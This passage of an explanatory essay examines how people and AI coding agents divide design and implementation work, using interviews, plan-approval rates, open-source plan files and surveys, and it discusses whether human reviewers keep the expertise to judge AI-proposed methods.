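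In the interviews, people from the same workforce said they mostly kept design to themselves. "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design," one engineer said. This could be consistent with the usage figures, since someone who asks Claude for three designs and picks one has used it for design but still made the decision. Another engineer described asking Claude to act as the expert and offer options in unfamiliar areas. The transcripts record the kind of work, not who made the final decision. The figures are also shares of use, so they don't show how much design work people did without Claude. Still, many interviewees called the boundary a moving target and expected to keep renegotiating it.

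Anthropic's staff are unusual because they build the tool and get early access to new models. They also answered the survey under their own names, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Their habits are more useful as an early sign of how others may come to work than as a description of ordinary offices.

At the software company Atlassian, engineers approved 82% of the plans that a coding agent called HULA generated for them. This could mean that they reviewed the plans carefully and found about four in five sound, or that they reviewed carelessly and occasionally rejected a plan for no good reason. Most of the practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed their plans or limited the time they spent on them, so the approval rate may not reflect careful review.

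Saved plans don't settle who chose the method either. Of the 85 plan files that Abubakar and colleagues found in open-source projects, 54 had sections on implementation steps, but only 26 had sections on architecture and design and 21 on constraints and decisions. For 27 of the files, the project's history lists an AI tool as a co-author of a change. The history doesn't show who drafted the plan, whether a developer edited it, or whether an agent ever used it. A team that wants to know later who chose a method would have to record that at the time.

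### Whether people stay able to judge

Someone who hands over the implementation for years may lose the knowledge needed to judge a method. Anthropic's 2025 study calls a version of this the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes coding skills that may fade when people rely on Claude to write the code. An Anthropic engineer said that solving a hard bug by hand means reading documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learning how the whole system works in the process. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this.

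The consultants' experience supports the same conclusion. The centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem by asking narrow questions and using the answers themselves. The cyborgs became better at working with AI but, by Walsh's account, gained little knowledge of the field. The self-automators gained neither knowledge of the field nor skill with AI. These findings come from a single task and seem to rest largely on recorded conversations and interviews, so they are better evidence of what people practised than of what they could do months later. People who were keen to learn may also have chosen to work like centaurs.

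On this evidence, setting the goal and arguing with the AI about its answers was not enough to build expertise in the subject. That should worry advocates of the split, because a person needs expertise to reject the survey comparison. The students who built a web game with an agent also understood their own code less well.

Knowing how to write code and knowing which method to use are different skills, and people may be able to lose one and keep the other. The accountant in Anthropic's example can judge a reconciliation script without knowing Python. Some of Anthropic's engineers compared Claude to earlier programming languages that freed programmers from managing the computer's memory by hand. Most programmers then lost their deep understanding of memory, and most of them didn't miss it.

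The comparison works less well when implementing a method can reveal problems with it. An analyst who loads the earnings records and looks at the averages is likely to notice that the surveyed men earned far more than the trainees before the programme, and to learn something about comparison groups that no coding rule would have taught. If an agent does this work and reports only the final estimate, the analyst misses that lesson and is no better prepared to plan the next analysis.

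Beginners have the most to lose, because people who start their careers by approving plans may never gain the experience needed to judge them. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work the hard way. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some senior colleagues have responded by occasionally doing tasks by hand that they know Claude could do.

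In Ververs and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers who used agents worried about becoming too reliant on AI tools. Heavier and lighter users were about equally worried, but heavier users were more likely to say that they trusted the tools more than themselves for many tasks. Their greater trust could be a sensible response to better tools or a symptom of fading skill. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and test them regularly on plans with known faults.

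### When the AI has the idea

People usually choose the method and the AI implements it, but they can also swap roles. Suppose mathematicians ask an AI to work on an open problem. The AI comes up with the main idea for a proof, and the mathematicians check the argument, simplify it and write it up clearly.

This would come close to the combination that no consultant chose, with the AI supplying the approach and people doing much of the careful work of turning it into a finished paper. The mathematicians would not be deferring to the AI, because they would have checked the argument, and people can often check a proof they could never have thought of. If they had insisted on choosing the method first, they might have kept the AI from finding the proof.

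The wage question has no such check, because nobody can prove from the trainees' records and the national survey that the surveyed men's earnings show what the trainees would have earned without the programme. An analyst can test the assumption, as Imbens and Xu did with earnings from before the training, but a comparison group can pass that test and still be wrong. If the AI proposes the group, the analyst has to judge the choice itself, which takes much of the knowledge needed to make it.
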